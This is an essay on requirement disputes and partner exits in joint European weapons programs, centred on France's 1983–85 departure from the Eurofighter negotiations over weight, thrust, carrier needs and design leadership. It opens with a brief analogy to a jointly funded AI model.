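# Requirement disputes and partner exits in joint weapons programs, and what they suggest for a jointly built AI

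## How a joint weapons program works and why states join one

In a joint weapons program, two or more states share the cost of developing a weapon and usually build it together. Heuninckx (2008), in *A Primer to Collaborative Defence Procurement in Europe*, gives an estimate of 59 such programs in Europe between the end of the Second World War and the turn of the century, 24 of them for aircraft or helicopters. The partners have to agree on what the weapon should do, who designs it and who may change it afterwards. Disagreements between partners about what the weapon should do have a long and fairly well documented history.

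The question now matters for artificial intelligence (AI) as well, because training a leading AI model is expensive enough that states without a large AI industry might pay for one jointly, and they would then have to agree on how it should behave. Such a model is made up of numbers set by training, called model weights, and whoever holds them can run and alter it. Post-training is further training that shapes how the model behaves, including what it refuses to do. A behavior specification is the written statement of how the model should act, and developers use post-training to try to make the model follow it. The specification resembles the requirement in a weapons program, which is the agreed written statement of what a weapon must be able to do. The comparison may be limited, since a partner can copy a model far more easily than an aircraft.

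### Phases, agreements and agencies

A weapons program moves through phases, and the governments decide before each one whether to pay for it. They begin with a feasibility study to find out whether a single design could meet their needs at an acceptable price. During project definition, they agree on the specification, budget, timetable and division of work. Development covers detailed design, prototypes and testing. In production, the companies build what each state has ordered. Support, meaning maintenance and upgrades, follows delivery. According to Heuninckx, it accounts for about half or more of what a major weapon costs its owner.

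The usual legal basis is a memorandum of understanding (MoU) between the governments, which sets out the program's aims and schedule, who manages the work, what each state pays and how much of the work its industry receives. Heuninckx, who worked at OCCAR, a European organization that manages joint programs, sees two difficulties with these agreements. Governments often sign separate MoUs for development, production and support, so nobody knows at the start how much each partner has committed overall. The legal force of an MoU also varies by country, and it is not always clear how firmly a signature binds. Separate agreements suit a cautious finance ministry, which can stop at the end of a phase, but they also give every partner regular chances to reopen the bargain, and renegotiating takes time. The National Audit Office told the British parliament in *Maximising the benefits of defence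 equipment co-operation* (2001) that the partners in the Medium Range TRIGAT anti-tank missile lost two years because they had underestimated how long it would take to agree on the arrangements for later phases.

Two bodies run the program from day to day. The first is usually an international agency that places contracts for all the partner governments, a task that a lead nation, often France, used to handle. The second is a consortium of the national manufacturers, who are both its shareholders and its subcontractors. In the European fighter program, which produced the Eurofighter Typhoon, the agency was NEFMA and the consortium was Eurofighter. Neither kind of body has much freedom. According to Heuninckx, governments have been unwilling to delegate real authority to the agencies, and some consortium members compete with each other elsewhere. Disputes therefore tend to move up to more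 senior officials and ministers. *Eurofighter Typhoon* (Ritchie 2025), a history written for the Royal Air Force's Air Historical Branch, finds that the fighter frequently needed the British defense secretary's personal intervention.

The requirement also develops in stages. For the European fighter, the air staffs wrote an outline target, then a staff target and finally a staff requirement, each more exact than the last. Ritchie follows the outline target through 1983. British officers opened talks in January and February, and in April the air staffs of Britain, France, West Germany, Italy and Spain met in Paris. They agreed on uncontroversial points: a new fighter for the mid-1990s with short take-off, limited costs, good performance in more than one role and preferably two engines. A working group then continued the talks, with generals discussing policy and colonels discussing detail.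 In October it became clear that a first draft could only list some national requirements side by side. Many of the draft's performance figures also rested on different assumptions, so the staffs had to recalculate them to a common baseline before they could compare them properly. They had an agreed outline by mid-November, but France still left the program in 1985.

The later stages took longer. The National Audit Office counted one year from the start of feasibility studies to agreement on the fighter's performance, and three more years to work out which parts could use existing designs and which needed new development. Some of that time was surely bureaucratic delay, but leaving no time for this work was risky. On a NATO frigate and an advanced short-range air-to-air missile, the partners agreed on performance but set aside no time to work out a detailed requirement. Both collaborations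 collapsed when fundamental differences emerged.

### What sharing saves

The economic case for a joint program begins with sharing the cost of development, which is largely fixed. A fighter costs about as much to design whether air forces buy 200 or 800 of it. In *The Economics of Smart Defense*, the British defense economist Hartley counted eight competing types of combat aircraft within NATO, involving seven nations. With a single type, they would have paid for development once and built more than 2,500 of the same aircraft. But he added that actual collaborations had been substantially inefficient, because the partners divide the work among themselves and duplicate their management.

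A joint design also tends to be more complicated than a national one, since it has to meet as many of the partners' wishes as possible. Total development cost therefore rises with the number of partners. A common rule of thumb, which Heuninckx takes from a RAND Corporation study that Mark Lorell wrote in 1980, puts the increase at the square root of that number:

joint development cost = national development cost × √(number of partners)

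Suppose a fighter would cost one country 10 billion to develop alone, and the total cost rises with the square root of the number of partners. Split equally, the cost for two partners would be about 14.1 billion, or 7.1 billion each, and for four it would be 20 billion, or 5 billion each. Each additional partner raises the total cost but lowers every member's share. The savings shrink as more partners join, with the second saving the first 2.9 billion and the fourth saving each of the other three only about 0.8 billion.

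British estimates fit the rule closely. The National Audit Office found five programs for which the defense ministry had estimated, at approval, the cost of both joint and national development.

| Program | Partners | Estimated joint cost (national cost = 100) | Square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurofighter | 4 | 196 | 200 |
| Common New Generation Frigate | 3 | 179 | 173 |
| Tornado combat aircraft | 3 | 161 | 173 |
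| Merlin Mark 1 helicopter | 2 | 143 | 141 |
| TRACER armored vehicle | 2 | 141 | 141 |

There are only five cases, and all of them compare one forecast with another. The auditors warned that nobody can check the estimate for an option a government did not choose. The close fit would also mean little if the ministry's estimators had used the same rule to produce their figures.

Equal shares are also a simplification. The Eurofighter partners divided costs and work in proportion to the number of aircraft each planned to buy, and Britain's share of the development work was 33 percent. If the joint program cost 196 percent of what a national one would have, as these estimates suggest, Britain paid roughly 65 percent of the national cost, compared with 49 percent under an equal four-way split.

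Opponents of collaboration put the gain much lower, at about 5 percent, because a state has to maintain its old equipment while it waits for the joint product. Heuninckx objects that national programs run late too. The evidence on whether collaboration adds delay is mixed. Hartley and Braddon (2014), in *Collaborative projects and the number of partner nations*, found no sign that additional partners lengthen development, but their sample was small, and they measured efficiency by time, so they did not test the square-root rule for cost. The National Audit Office found an average delay of 28 months across 36 joint procurement programs with British participation and attributed 11 of those months to collaboration.

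Joint production saves less money than joint development. A study of French defense contracts cited by Heuninckx implies that two states buying equal quantities together would pay 9 percent less per unit, and three states 14 percent less. Those savings depend on efficient factories, but partners often insist on their own assembly lines, and consultants to the National Audit Office estimated that joint programs achieve only about half the economies of scale of national ones. The savings also depend on every partner keeping to the plan. When Germany cut its order for a joint artillery-locating radar, COBRA, from 28 systems to 5 in 1993, the unit price rose by 25 percent, which none of the partners could afford, and renegotiating the program took 42 months.

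Michael Heseltine, who became British defense secretary in January 1983, was the European fighter's most energetic promoter. He argued more than once that a national aircraft would cost 15 to 20 percent more to develop than a joint one. He also told the prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, that the partners would need 800 to 1,000 aircraft between them and might export nearly as many again. The square-root rule would suggest a much larger difference in development cost, but his percentage is compatible with the rule if he meant the cost of the whole purchase. For example, development might account for 25 of a national bill of 100. If Britain paid 65 percent of that development cost in a joint program and production became 5 percent cheaper, its joint bill would be 87.5, and the national aircraft would cost about 14 percent more.

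Ritchie does not directly dispute Heseltine's figure, but he objects that Heseltine left out the cost of managing the collaboration: four national approval processes where one would have done, constant negotiation, and a volume of paperwork that he calls "truly staggering". He has no doubt that this took time and money, but writes that it is not easy to calculate how much of the predicted savings it consumed. A partner in a program like Eurofighter probably paid less than it would have paid alone, but nobody has established how much less.

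Money is only part of the reason for joining. Heuninckx argues that collaboration is the only way most European states can influence the design of the most expensive weapons and still afford them. The alternative is to buy what another country designed for itself. Some states join mainly to benefit their industry. Italy, for example, paid half the development cost of the EH101 helicopter, although Britain planned to buy more of them. Other states contribute more money to gain influence. In the TRACER program, Britain wanted 316 vehicles and the United States wanted between 1,000 and 1,500, yet Britain paid half the cost of project definition to keep an equal say. Armed forces and manufacturers may also see an advantage in joint programs because they are harder for a finance minister to cancel than national ones.

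### When a partner stays and when it leaves

These motives can be put into one comparison. A partner stays as long as

value of the joint product, as compromised − its share of the cost > value of its outside option − exit cost

A state's outside option is what it would gain by leaving to build alone, join another program or buy abroad, minus the price of doing so. The exit cost is the payments owed, lost work, delay and damaged relations that result from leaving itself. Only future spending counts, because money already spent is gone whether the partner stays or leaves.

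Leaving production aside, the fighter costs 10 to develop alone. A state that values its own ideal design at 12 would come out 2 ahead by building alone. In the four-nation program, the state pays 5. If compromises reduce the aircraft's value to the state to 8, it comes out 3 ahead and has no reason to leave. If its partners then insist on features that make the aircraft too heavy for its purposes, and the value drops to 6, the state is only 1 ahead. It would then gain by leaving to build alone if leaving costs less than 1.

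A high exit cost can keep a state in a program whose product it no longer wants. Britain's needs changed, and it decided not to buy the Long Range TRIGAT, an anti-tank missile. It stayed in the development program with a smaller share of the cost, because withdrawing completely would have cost more. The partners needed a year to renegotiate the memorandum of understanding to account for this decision.

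No ministry has exact numbers for such a comparison, and a government rarely has a single opinion about them. The air force may care most about weight and range, the finance ministry about the next payment, and the manufacturer about who designs the engine. Official papers are also incomplete. The National Audit Office noted that most MoUs do not mention industrial and political aims, even where these may be what keeps a state committed. An outsider can usually establish what a partner had to pay more reliably than how much it valued the weapon.

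Disputes over a joint product can end in exit, threatened exit, forced redesign or expulsion. In an exit, a partner withdraws and pursues its outside option. The others may carry on, usually with delays and at greater expense. France and then Germany, for example, pulled out of procuring a joint anti-tank mine with Britain, and their withdrawal delayed the mine by eighteen months. If the others cannot replace the partner that leaves, the program ends. In a threatened exit, a state makes a demand and threatens to leave, but then stays, either because the others have made concessions or because it has found leaving too expensive. The others take the threat seriously only if the state's outside option is credible.

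In a forced redesign, the partners change the common product because one of them will not accept it as it stands. The National Audit Office traced £100 million of cost overruns to a redefinition of requirements that followed German worries about the price of Eurofighter. A threat to leave may well lead to such a redesign, so both can occur in one dispute. In an expulsion, the other partners, or the state that leads the program, remove a member that would rather have stayed. This makes sense for them only if the program is worth more to them without that member, even after they take over its share of the bill.

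## How France left the European fighter, 1983 to 1985

France, Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain spent a little over two years negotiating over a common fighter. In August 1985, France refused to sign the agreement that Britain, West Germany and Italy made in Turin, and it later built the Rafale alone. The most detailed record of the talks is British. Ritchie draws on defense ministry files whose writers were often exasperated with the French. French accounts are shorter, and several come from people who worked on the Rafale. The two sides agree on much of what happened but differ on why the talks failed.

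### The failure of 1981 and what followed

Companies from three of these countries had already tried to develop a fighter together. British Aerospace and the German company MBB proposed the European Combat Aircraft, and the French manufacturer Dassault joined them. They agreed on the general shape, with two engines, a triangular (delta) wing and small control surfaces, called canards, in front of the wing. The project collapsed in 1981 over money, the air forces' differing requirements, and France's disagreement with the others about who should lead and which engine to use. All of these disputes came back after 1983. Ritchie thinks the governments should have prepared for that, and he blames "corporate amnesia" for their failure to do so.

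After the collapse, each side worked on its own aircraft. British Aerospace developed a demonstrator, the EAP, with some money from German and Italian industry. A demonstrator tests an airframe and its controls without the radar and weapons of a combat aircraft. Keith Hayward writes in The Aviation Historian that the West German government pressed MBB to leave the EAP to avoid upsetting the balance between Britain and France. Dassault had the ACX, which became the Rafale demonstrator. Theatrum Belli's *L'épopée du Rafale* traces the company's work on it back to 1978.

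The ACX gave France a much better alternative to a joint fighter than the EAP gave Britain. The French already expected to turn the ACX into an operational aircraft if necessary, while the Royal Air Force (RAF) learned in January 1983 that it was unlikely to get a new fighter unless other countries shared the work. Ritchie judges that only France could realistically consider building a fighter alone. In late 1984, British arms sales officials suggested that an all-British fighter would be better than further compromise, but its cost would probably have ruled it out. Britain's fallback was a four-nation aircraft that depended on West Germany, which did not want to go ahead without France.

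In July 1983, Britain's head of defense sales predicted most of this. He warned that France would probably ask for design leadership on the airframe and for an engine based on the M88, which the French company SNECMA was developing. He preferred a program with only West Germany and Italy, Britain's partners on the Tornado. Ritchie objects that the West German government would have refused to exclude France until Britain had made a serious effort to include it.

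The air staffs agreed on an outline target in November 1983, but it left the main differences unresolved. Four of the countries wanted a fighter mainly for air combat and air defense. France gave more weight to attacking ground targets and raised the possibility of flying from aircraft carriers. The four wanted at least 14 tonnes of thrust from the two engines together, while France treated 14 tonnes as the maximum. The four were open to using an existing engine, but France wanted a new one. An existing engine would have left SNECMA, the French engine maker, with little to do. French officers came to several meetings without authority to negotiate. At the London meeting in mid-November, they telephoned Paris four times on the first day and returned the next morning ready to compromise.

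### The 9.5-tonne compromise

The five defense ministers met in Madrid in July 1984 and ordered a feasibility study of an aircraft weighing no more than 9.5 tonnes empty, without fuel or weapons. Heseltine, the British defense secretary, described this limit in a letter to Thatcher as a compromise with his French counterpart, Charles Hernu. Heseltine's military advisers thought the aircraft needed to weigh about 10.5 tonnes, and the French had started at 8.5. Hayward reports a wider gap, between a British "12 tonnes" concept and a French single-engined design of 8.5. The letter is better evidence of what the ministers negotiated, and the French ACX had two engines rather than the one Hayward describes.

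Ministers used weight as a proxy for cost, because a heavier fighter usually carries more expensive equipment. A British brief described weight as an unsatisfactory measure of cost, but nobody had a better one. The ministers had also not quite agreed on what the 9.5-tonne figure meant. Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain expected the aircraft to gain another quarter of a tonne during development, as aircraft usually do, while France regarded the figure as a rigid limit.

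On October 11, 1984, in Rome, the five chiefs of air staff signed the more exact staff target. To get the French signature, the British accepted the lowest level of maneuverability the outline target allowed. By the end of the month, an interim study by the manufacturers had found that an aircraft of the agreed 9.5 tonnes could not meet the target. The French wanted to lower the target, while the British wanted to allow a heavier aircraft. British procurement officials doubted that a 9.5-tonne aircraft would be any better than the American F-18, which was already in service.

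The armaments directors, who are the countries' senior procurement officials, met in Bonn on November 12. Their report recorded these differences:

| | France | Britain, West Germany, Italy and Spain |
|---|---|---|
| Thrust of each engine (kilonewtons, kN) | 80/82 | 90 |
| Wing area (square meters) | 47.5 | 50 |
| Standard engine bay | No | Yes |
| Allowance for weight growth (kg) | 250 | 250–600 |

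The standard engine bay mattered as much for industrial reasons as for technical ones. The British wanted a bay that could fit a Rolls-Royce engine, an American engine or a new one, which would have made it easier to do without SNECMA's.

### What weight, thrust and wing area do to a fighter

A fighter turns by using the lift of its wings. At a given speed, a larger wing can produce more lift, and a heavier aircraft needs more, so the weight carried by each square meter of wing largely determines how tightly the aircraft can turn for a moment. Tight turns also create drag, which the engines have to overcome for the aircraft to keep turning without losing speed. Thrust per tonne determines how long the aircraft can sustain a turn, and also how well it climbs and accelerates. In *Design Optimization for a Family of Multi-Role Combat Aircraft* (1987), Hironde, who managed the Rafale program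 at Dassault, lists the same quantities as the basis for choosing a fighter's size. He calls this choice decisive because it constrains everything that follows.

The November figures give a rough idea of what the two sides were arguing about. On a 9.5-tonne aircraft, the French wing would carry 200 kilograms per square meter and the other countries' wing 190. Two French engines of 82 kN would provide 17.3 kN per tonne, and two engines of 90 kN would provide 18.9. The four-nation aircraft would therefore have about 5 percent less weight per square meter of wing and 10 percent more thrust for its weight. But if it gained the full 600 kilograms, its wing would carry 202 kilograms per square meter, slightly more than the French one, and its thrust would fall to 17.8 kN per tonne. Weight gained during development could thus cancel the advantage of the larger wing and about two thirds of the advantage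 in thrust. These calculations use empty weights, which exclude the fuel and missiles a fighter carries in combat, so they show only the direction and approximate size of the effect.

The aircraft's weight also affected how much equipment it could hold. British officers concluded in March 1985 that they might accept some loss of performance, but that a 9.5-tonne aircraft had no room for equipment they considered essential. A 9.75-tonne version with an extra 10 centimeters of fuselage had enough room.

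### Two designs instead of one

The ministers met again in The Hague on November 22, 1984, and could not agree on one set of figures. They ordered more studies, and officials then chose aircraft weights of 9.25, 9.5 and 9.75 tonnes to examine. In February 1985, the manufacturers returned with two separate designs, because Dassault had refused to discuss technical matters with the other four companies. Rolls-Royce and its German and Italian partners proposed a 90 kN engine, and SNECMA proposed one of 81 kN, though SNECMA, unlike Dassault, seemed willing to work with the others.

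In March, the British armaments director suggested that the governments tell their companies to produce one design. His German colleague strongly agreed, but the French director refused to instruct Dassault to do so. When the German defense minister, Manfred Woerner, met the companies in April, Dassault said that French rules prevented it from sharing technical information until the governments had signed memoranda of understanding that firmly committed them to the project and gave Dassault the lead. Neither Woerner nor Heseltine believed this explanation. In any case, the other governments could hardly promise the lead to a company that would not show them its work.

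British officials suspected that France was delaying on purpose. The ambassador in Paris reported in late March that delay helped France because the longer the European fighter took, the more of its existing Mirage 2000s Dassault could sell, and the closer the ACX came to being a credible alternative. Hayward also mentions a French wish to protect Mirage exports. The motive is plausible, but the files contain British suspicions and no French order to delay. Ritchie accepts that the French did want partners for the ACX, on their own terms, and spent several years looking for them. Dassault could wait whether it hoped to win the others over or to proceed without them.

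The British were not entirely open about weight either. They estimated that the 9.75-tonne aircraft would enter service at 10.325 tonnes, and that the equipment the RAF wanted to add would bring it to about 10.65. The officer responsible for air requirements noted that this last figure "need not be agreed internationally". The partners would approve the basic aircraft, and each country could then add its own equipment. Heseltine still found it hard to believe that a quarter of a tonne could decide the matter. Air Marshal Donald Hall replied that the real difference in service would be closer to three quarters of a tonne, and that the aircraft's usefulness depended on it. The French were therefore right to expect the weight to grow, but the British were also right that the aircraft everyone had signed for could not be built at 9.5 tonnes.

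### The carrier requirement

In April 1985, the French delegation again asked for a fighter that could operate from aircraft carriers. It referred to the French carrier *Foch*, whose catapult, arresting gear, deck and lift limited which aircraft it could operate. The delegation said the fighter would have to weigh less than 9.75 tonnes in service, with a wing of 49 square meters and engines of 82 kN of thrust.

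The reason for such limits is the energy involved in stopping an aircraft on a short deck:

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

A heavier aircraft also has to land faster, because its wing needs more lift. With the same wing, an aircraft that is 10 percent heavier has to land about 5 percent faster. The arresting gear then has to absorb 21 percent more energy, because the energy rises with the square of the weight. The catapult also has to supply more energy at take-off. A larger wing reduces the landing speed, but it adds weight, and the aircraft still has to fit on the carrier's elevator. The United States could fly heavier aircraft from its carriers, which were about twice the size of the French ones (Antoine Coursimault, *Le Rafale*, CAIA, 2015).

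The other four countries rejected the request. The French navy had not signed the staff target, and the manufacturers had instructions to leave naval needs out of their studies. The British saw the request as one more obstacle that France had invented late in the talks. But according to Coursimault, who worked on the Rafale at the French procurement agency, the agency's engineers had begun asking in 1978 whether one aircraft could serve both the air force and the navy. The navy urgently needed to replace its aging Crusader fighters, while the air force was in less of a hurry. Coursimault quotes an admiral who said that a good carrier aircraft could be made into a good air force aircraft, but not the reverse.

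The requirement was therefore probably not a pretext, though it was less firm than later French accounts imply. Some naval officers considered smaller carriers with vertical-landing aircraft, until modeling showed that such aircraft could not fly all the missions. Buying the American F-18 also remained an option, and France's political leaders chose between it and a naval Rafale only years later. GlobalSecurity's *Rafale* reports that the navy would have preferred the American aircraft. France had a real need, but it had failed to get it into the document that all five air forces signed.

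### From London to Turin

The British cabinet's defense committee set its conditions on May 7, 1985. They included engines of at least 92 kN, equal development shares of about 25 percent for Britain, France and West Germany, and every effort to keep France from leading the airframe. Nine days later, at a ministerial meeting in Rome, Heseltine was alone. Woerner refused to go above 9.5 tonnes, and Italy and Spain wavered. In the following weeks, Woerner's air staff and engineers convinced him that the limit would seriously weaken the aircraft. He reluctantly accepted 9.75 tonnes, and Italy followed. This was probably the turning point, because the British could now offer West Germany a four-nation aircraft that its air force wanted.

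Ministers met in London on June 17 and 18. The other four countries wanted an equal partnership, but France asked for a design office in Paris and a French technical director. Heseltine told Thatcher that this would amount to French domination of the project. The disagreement over the aircraft's weight may have been only the measurable part of a deeper dispute over who would control the design.

West Germany and Italy were still reluctant to break with France, so the ministers agreed to try once more, with a deadline of July 15. The Germans found a formula for the weight: 9.5 tonnes for the aircraft, plus 140 kilograms for equipment and 110 kilograms as a reserve, or 9.75 tonnes in total. The companies would study engines of 91.7, 90 and 84 kN, the last of which France preferred. The statement from the meeting implied that if this attempt failed, the countries that could agree would go ahead.

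Heseltine invited the air staffs to try different combinations of thrust and wing area in British flight simulators at Warton. The French asked for much broader studies and for changes to the staff target, and they sent officers of lower rank than the British had proposed. Only the Germans and Italians flew the simulators. Afterwards, Britain, West Germany and Italy favored 91.7 kN of thrust and a wing area of 50 square meters. Spain thought 87 kN was enough, and France wanted another six months to a year of study.

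The companies met in Turin at about the same time to examine a design that combined features of both proposals. Dassault said it would need six to nine months to verify the others' data but could begin work on its own design at once. By July 15, Dassault and the other four companies had again produced separate reports. For a 91 kN engine, the four proposed a wing of 51 square meters and Dassault proposed one of 46.3. British officials concluded that Dassault's aircraft would not turn as well.

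Chancellor Helmut Kohl greatly valued relations with France and wanted a last compromise. On July 23, the Germans proposed a 9.75-tonne aircraft with 89–90 kN engines and a wing area of 49–50 square meters. France rejected this and offered 86 or 87 kN, with few other changes. It also questioned giving Britain, France and West Germany 24.5 percent of the work each, an arrangement Hernu had seemed to accept.

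The gap in thrust, which had been 8 to 10 kN in November, was between 2 and 4 kN by late July. Woerner and Heseltine had privately agreed that they could go down to 89 kN of thrust and a wing of 49.5 square meters, and the French had said in April that the *Foch* could take a wing of 49 square meters. The air forces did want different aircraft, but their stated figures were now close enough that governments determined to stay together could probably have settled them. The remaining differences do not easily explain why a program worth billions broke up.

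The armaments directors held the decisive meeting in Turin, from August 1 into the early hours of August 2. Britain, West Germany and Italy signed an agreement to proceed with a 9.75-tonne aircraft with 90 kN engines and a 50-square-meter wing. Britain and West Germany would each have 38 percent of the work and Italy 24 percent. The Spanish representative could not yet commit his government. The three countries gave Spain and France until August 15 to say whether they were still interested. Thatcher wrote to the Spanish prime minister within a day. Spain obtained a few more weeks and signed on September 12, while France let the deadline pass.

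French sources disagree on the exact date of France's exit. *27 mars 1994 : vol inaugural de l'Eurofighter 2000 Typhoon* (2025), published by IRSEM, the French defense ministry's research institute, places it in July. Droit's *L'European Fighter Aircraft* (2010), which traces the negotiations from 1978, gives August 1. The disagreement is understandable, since France left by not signing an agreement. Leaving cost France little because no memorandum of understanding yet bound the five governments to pay for a next phase. Its main cost was losing partners who would have shared the bill. Ritchie thinks a French withdrawal later in the program would have caused far greater difficulties.

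The French government was divided over the European fighter. While the directors were meeting in Turin, the French prime minister told Thatcher that France's technicians opposed it but that President François Mitterrand strongly favored it. Mitterrand had taken little part in the talks until that summer, and shortly before Turin he had declined to see Heseltine. In October, he proposed that French companies work on the European fighter and the others on the Rafale. The four partners asked for details, received only general ideas and suspected another delay. A new French government did not pursue the proposal in 1986. France then invited Spain to join the Rafale in 1987 and again in 1988, but Spain stayed with the European fighter.

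### What each side got

The weight problem continued after France left. The four remaining partners turned the staff target into a staff requirement and signed it in December 1985. In January 1986, the manufacturers reported that they could not meet it within the limits agreed in Turin. Their latest estimate for the aircraft was 9.905 tonnes, and meeting the full requirement would add 612 kilograms. The total of 10.517 tonnes exceeded the agreed 9.75 and was almost exactly what British advisers had wanted before the Madrid compromise. West Germany, which worried about cost, objected strongly. The engineers lightened the design, and the air staffs relaxed some demands. In July 1987, the partners accepted a weight of up to 10 tonnes. The following year, they wrote that limit into the contract terms, with a list of controlled exceptions.

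The French aircraft became smaller. Hironde writes that France "had to withdraw" because the size chosen for the European fighter was too large. According to GlobalSecurity, Dassault had built its demonstrator to the size of the five-nation requirement, then made the production version about 2,000 pounds (0.9 tonnes) lighter. If the demonstrator was close to the 9.5 tonnes of the Madrid compromise, the new design weighed about 8.6 tonnes, nearly what France had first asked for. Once the two sides separated, each moved back toward the aircraft it had originally wanted. This fits well with Droit's conclusion that the countries never harmonized their military needs, although he also blames the difficulty of balancing national sovereignty with European cooperation.

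| | Rafale | Eurofighter Typhoon |
|---|---|---|
| First flight of a demonstrator | July 1986 | August 1986 (the British EAP) |
| Approval of development | February 1987 | October 1988 |
| First flight of a development aircraft | 1991 | March 1994 |

France moved faster at first. It approved development twenty months before the four partners did, and its aircraft first flew about three years before theirs. The partners took until 1990 to choose a radar. But France then had to stretch out its program because of the cost. Its navy, which had been in a hurry in the early 1980s, received its first two Rafales only in December 2000.

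In *Question écrite n° 61153*, a written question to the defense minister, the French deputy Maujouan du Gasset mentioned an estimate of 40 billion francs for developing the Rafale alone, when the program was already well advanced. Ritchie writes that France paid far more than it had expected, though its program was simpler to manage because French companies built almost the entire aircraft. He also believes the four-nation program probably benefited from France's departure, since five partners would have had even more trouble staying together when the Cold War ended. Nobody can test this, but the remaining four still had many disagreements after France left.

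Exports were one of the original attractions of a joint aircraft. In November 1985, Heseltine regretted that Europe's manufacturers would now spend twenty years competing with similar aircraft in the same markets. The Rafale did not win its first foreign contracts, from Egypt and Qatar, until 2015. The French defense minister, Jean-Yves Le Drian, then wrote in CAIA's magazine that the much-criticized decision of 1985, which he described as a choice to keep an aircraft that could perform several roles and fly from carriers, had paid off. Patrick Bellouard, a former head of the French procurement agency's aircraft programs, agreed in the same issue that France had chosen the right specifications, and he credited the French teams with preventing cost overruns that the country could not have afforded. But he regretted the failure to agree on a common aircraft and doubted that France could pay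 for the next one by itself. Euronext's *France's Dassault open to cooperation after fighter programme collapse* reports that when the Franco-German successor collapsed in 2026, Dassault's chief executive said that building alone was possible again but did not claim that the money was necessarily there.

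## Design leadership and work-share behind disputes over requirements

By the end of July 1985, France and its partners were at most 4 kilonewtons apart on the thrust of the European fighter's engines. The air forces may still have wanted aircraft too different to combine, but the argument over weight and thrust may also have been about whose companies would design the fighter. The figures fit both explanations, so choosing between them requires some understanding of what a share of the work is worth.

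### How partners divide the work

Partners usually divide work according to planned orders, funding or competition. The traditional European rule is *juste retour*, French for "fair return". In *The European armaments industry at the crossroads*, Moravcsik explains that under this rule each country bears costs and receives work in proportion to the money it provides and the units it buys. The governments then negotiate who does which task and try to spread the technically demanding ones fairly. He wrote around 1990 that nearly all successful European joint projects had used this rule.

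A country's share of orders can differ from its share of funding, as Italy's did in the EH101 helicopter program. In the later French, German and Spanish fighter program, each country provided a third of the money and received work in proportion, according to SLDinfo's *Coalition of the Unwilling*.

Under competition, the best bid wins wherever the company is based. Moravcsik cites savings of up to 10 percent of procurement budgets from American and British experiments. But he thinks European politicians are unlikely to let a "national champion", the main domestic maker of a type of weapon, go out of business. Competition in joint programs is therefore mostly between subcontractors, such as the two groups of companies that bid for the European fighter's radar. Even there, a government that is owed a share of the work may not accept the best bid.

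Dividing work by planned orders gives every government a reason to exaggerate its order. Suppose three countries each plan to buy 200 aircraft, and a fourth expects to buy 150 but announces 250. The fourth country's companies receive 250/850 of the work, or 29 percent, instead of 150/750, or 20 percent. During development, the country pays for the extra work itself, because its share of the bill rises too. It gains during production, when each government pays for its own aircraft. If it finally buys 150 and keeps its share, its factories do 29 percent of the work on 750 aircraft. That equals the work of building 221 complete aircraft, and the other three governments pay for the work beyond the 150 it buys.

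Partners can guard against this by recalculating the shares when orders fall or by charging a partner that cuts its order, though moving work between factories that have already bought their tools is expensive. Showing that the incentive exists is much easier than showing that a particular government acted on it. Needs and budgets change for honest reasons, and a later cut, such as Germany's to its Eurofighter order, does not prove that the original figure was false.

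Export forecasts are even easier to inflate. In December 1984, British Aerospace insisted that work-share should follow the partners' own purchase commitments and exclude exports that one of them might bring in. Ritchie reads this as a reference to France. The French had a reasonable argument for counting exports, since Dassault had exported 60 to 70 percent of its production over the previous decade. Foreign orders make an aircraft cheaper for everyone. Moravcsik quotes a common rule of thumb that the unit price falls by 15 to 20 percent each time production doubles.

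### Why leading the design is worth more than hours of work

A share of the work keeps a factory busy for as long as the program lasts. Design leadership also helps a company win the next program, because the leader learns how to make the airframe, engine, radar and software work together. A subcontractor can build good wings for twenty years without learning this. The political scientists Marc DeVore and Moritz Weiss cite the Spanish manufacturer CASA, which gradually lost some of its ability to integrate whole systems as Spain took part in many joint projects.

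British officials had the same worry before the five-nation talks began. A Treasury memo of April 1982, quoted in The Aviation Historian, warned that British Aerospace would "forfeit its design capability" in conventional combat aircraft without the P.110, a fighter it had proposed. The RAF would then have to buy such aircraft abroad, probably from the United States or France.

Dassault still had this problem thirty years later. In a presentation to the French parliament, Edelstenne (2012), then the company's chief executive, assumed no new combat aircraft would appear before 2035 to 2040, although the Rafale would be in service until 2065. He asked how the company could keep the skills to modernize and support the Rafale until then. When engineers who have designed a complete fighter retire, those who have only modified one may not be able to replace them.

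Leadership also affects exports. In *France Demands 80% of FCAS Sixth-Gen Fighter Workshare, Straining German Partnership*, Defense-Aerospace attributes French support for Dassault's recent claims partly to the export leverage that comes with controlling the design. The Jaguar, an Anglo-French attack aircraft of the 1960s and 1970s, competed for exports with the French partner's own Mirage F1. DeVore and Weiss report that the British partner negotiated all four of the Jaguar's export contracts against stiff French opposition. Dassault sold 457 Mirage F1s to ten customers, compared with 192 Jaguars sold to four.

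A fighter stays in service for two decades or more, so a company that loses one large contract may not survive to compete for the next. Moravcsik calls the resulting political pressure to give each manufacturer a steady flow of contracts the "follow-on imperative". While the Rafale was still in development, Serge Dassault was already claiming the lead on a later European fighter, according to the journalist Gilbert Sedbon. The partners in such a program are also future competitors. The University of Montpellier's *Delays Surrounding the Aircraft of the Future* warns that cooperating with a foreign company can give that company the means to compete later.

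Dassault had particular reason to worry in the 1980s because, as Moravcsik estimates, it had to build around 40 aircraft a year for export to avoid radical restructuring. It received only one new foreign order in 1986 and 1987 combined. This shortage of orders came after France's exit, but it suggests what the company had at stake when it refused to become one of five equal partners.

### The case for a real difference in requirements

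Sancho Gonzalez (1990), in *NATO Armaments Cooperation*, concluded that France withdrew because the countries struggled to agree on common requirements. He also found that every country had defended its own economic interests, but he did not think this caused France to leave. He was a major in the Spanish Air Force and worked from published sources, long before the British defense ministry's account appeared.

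There is good evidence for his view. France wanted a cheaper aircraft that could attack ground targets and fly from carriers, and it had been interested in a naval version since before the talks began. West Germany, which had no fighter of its own to promote, also resisted a heavier aircraft because of cost until the early summer of 1985. The preference for a small aircraft was therefore not just a pretext for advancing Dassault's interests.

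The dispute over a quarter of a tonne also looks more serious when one considers the aircraft's weight in service. Heseltine could not believe that 0.25 tonnes, less than 3 percent of the aircraft's empty weight, was decisive. Air Marshal Hall replied that the difference in service would be nearer 0.75 tonnes, which is plausible. The French design already included 250 kilograms for growth, so it would have entered service at about 9.5 tonnes. The other companies had made no such allowance, and British Aerospace expected their 9.75-tonne version to reach 10.325 tonnes. The gap in service would thus have been about 0.8 tonnes, or 9 percent of the lighter aircraft's weight.

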